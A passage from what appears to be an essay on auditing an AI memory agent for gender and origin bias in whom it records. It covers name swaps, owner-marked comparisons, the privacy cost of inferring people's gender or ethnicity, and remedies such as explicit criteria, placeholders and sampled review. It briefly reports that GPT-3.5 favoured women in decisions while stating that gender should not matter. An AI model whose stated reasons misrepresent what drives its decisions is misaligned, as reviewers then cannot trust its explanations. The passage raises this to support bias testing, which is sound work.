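If the ratio of women's to men's entry rates were about 0.70 whenever the instructions said "notable" and 0.90 whenever they asked for people the owner needs to contact, the wording would be the cause. If the ratio varied mainly between models, the cause would be the model. A ratio of 0.70 in every run would suggest that the cause was either the sources or a tendency all three models shared, and a name swap could show which.

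The documents have to be the same in every run. *MemAudit* gave several memory systems the same tasks and the same simulated user, but the conversations still diverged because what a system remembered affected its later replies. In one example, two systems recorded that the user valued fairness and two did not. With live conversations, it's hard to tell how much of such a difference comes from the memory system and how much from what the user happened to say. Fixed meeting notes avoid this problem and a similar one in LLMpedia, where Saeed and Razniewski had each model judge names from its own articles rather than from a shared set.

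Another way to audit the agent's decisions is to compare them with the owner's. The owner marks which candidates should have an entry before seeing what the agent decided.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Owner wants an entry | 60 | 60 |
| Agent created it | 33 (55%) | 45 (75%) |
| Agent missed it | 27 (45%) | 15 (25%) |
| Agent created an entry the owner didn't want | 9 | 15 |

The counts are still 42 women and 60 men, but the gap is now harder to defend because the owner wanted entries for equal numbers of women and men, and the agent missed nearly twice as many women as men. If the owner had wanted exactly the entries the agent created, the agent would have served its owner's purposes, and any unfairness would lie in the owner's preferences or in the sources.

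Owners may undervalue the same people the agent does, so an owner's list is not a neutral standard. For a company's shared memory, employees whom the record affects, such as the technician who fixed the pump, should also contribute to the list. Having two people mark the same candidates would show how much of the disagreement with the agent is ordinary human disagreement.

### When gender or origin is unknown

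All of these comparisons except the name swap require the auditor to know each person's group. Suppose the sources mention another 100 people whose gender isn't clear, and 10 of them have entries. If those 10 are all women and the other 90 are all men, women's entry rate becomes 52/210 and men's 60/290, a ratio of 1.20. If the 10 are men and the 90 are women, the ratio is 0.43. Neither extreme is likely, but without learning more about these people, the auditor can't even tell which group is worse off.

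Leaving out people of unknown gender isn't safe either. A text usually reveals someone's gender through a pronoun or a title, and the less it contains about a person, the less likely it is to include one. These people will therefore mostly be those mentioned only in passing, who are also the least likely to get an entry. Dropping them removes many of the refusals that the audit is meant to examine.

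Reading the whole document can reduce the number of people whose gender is unknown. Mekky and colleagues had a language model infer applicants' gender from the text of European human rights cases, which cut the unknown share from 38.6% to 15.1%. They checked 50 of the cases by hand and found no obvious pattern of errors.

Guessing from names alone is riskier. Language models given only a name correctly identify the self-reported race of 75–85% of people, according to earlier research cited in *Who Gets Counted?* But some models decline to label difficult names, which makes them look more accurate than they are. One model appeared to outperform a specialised program only for this reason. If a model declines more often for one group, the audit will leave out a larger share of that group, and the usual correction for wrong labels won't account for the missing people.

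*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) is more positive, finding that language models outperformed a standard method based on US census data, especially for surnames missing from the census list. Those tests used American voters, so an audit of a record about people in Lagos and London would have to check the labels against local people's own descriptions.

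Labelling people also creates sensitive information about them without their consent. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o could produce 11 characteristics of ordinary people, including gender and languages, with at least 60% accuracy. In its studies of European residents, 72% of participants wanted control over what models associate with their names. A list of employees' presumed ethnic origins could do more harm than the gap it was meant to measure.

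Auditors can limit the damage by asking people to describe themselves, keeping the answers outside the agent's memory, publishing only totals, and deleting the individual labels afterwards. Kronk notes that privacy fundamentally limits audits of gender and sexual diversity, and for small groups even a total can identify someone. Name swaps with invented people avoid the problem, which is a good reason for a private owner to start with them.

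### Remedies to test

An auditor can test a remedy by running the agent on the same documents with and without it. The comparison should cover the gap between groups, the number of people the owner wanted pages for but who didn't get one, and the total number of pages. The total matters because giving everyone a page closes the gap in entries but does the most harm to privacy.

Explicit criteria could replace words such as "notable". *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) describes a system in which the model only labels each stored memory, for example by its subject and whether it is temporary, and a fixed program uses the labels to determine what the agent may do with that memory. The same division could work for entries. The model would label each person by whether the owner has to deal with them and whether they caused something that the document describes. The program would create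 a page if either was true.

The surveyor would qualify on the first question, and the porter, who smelled the gas leak, would qualify on the second. An auditor could also see which of the two answers differed between women and men. Explicit criteria aren't automatically fairer, though. The two-source rule, for example, can widen a gap in mentions.

Scores can also make the decision explicit. The system in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) rates each possible memory from 0 to 1 on usefulness, confidence, novelty, recency and type, weights the ratings, and accepts, updates or rejects the memory. An agent using it could log every rejection with its five ratings. But the system learns its decision rule, so it could learn past unfairness too. It also removes greetings and other "low-value content" before scoring, so a receptionist who appears only in such passages would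 never receive a score.

Logging the model's reasons would help reviewers find factual mistakes, such as the claim that a person appears in only one source, but it would be less reliable for detecting prejudice. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 slightly favoured women when choosing between immigration applicants, even though it answered that gender should not influence such decisions. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but reviewers can run the same test on newer ones by changing only the name and checking whether the decision changes while the stated reason stays the same.

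Hiding names during the decision is a more direct safeguard. The agent would see a placeholder while it decided who deserved a page, and the program would restore the name before writing. Wang and Song tried a version of this for labelling facts. They ran each text with and without the name, and when the results differed, they used the one from the text without the name. This raised Luna's accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9% but required two requests for every text. Placeholders wouldn't help people the sources rarely mention, and the agent would need another way to tell apart two people with the same name.

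Owners could also review a random sample of refusals. Anand and colleagues recommend auditing memories with high importance, which may catch a mayor whose page has grown for no good reason, but only a sample of refusals would reveal the porter. Ideally, the sample would also include some accepted people, and owners would review it without seeing anyone's name or the agent's decisions.

Human reviewers bring their own assumptions. Alexander (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had 500 people choose which of 506 cases of biased decisions most deserved further review. Participants often treated a disparity as a trait of the group and asked whether it seemed plausible, sometimes relying on stereotypes. A reviewer who expects porters to be unimportant may approve the porter's omission for the same reason the agent left him out. Asking reviewers specific questions,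 such as whether anyone acted on what the person reported, might reduce this bias. An auditor could test this by giving half the reviewers the questions and the other half only the agent's original instructions.
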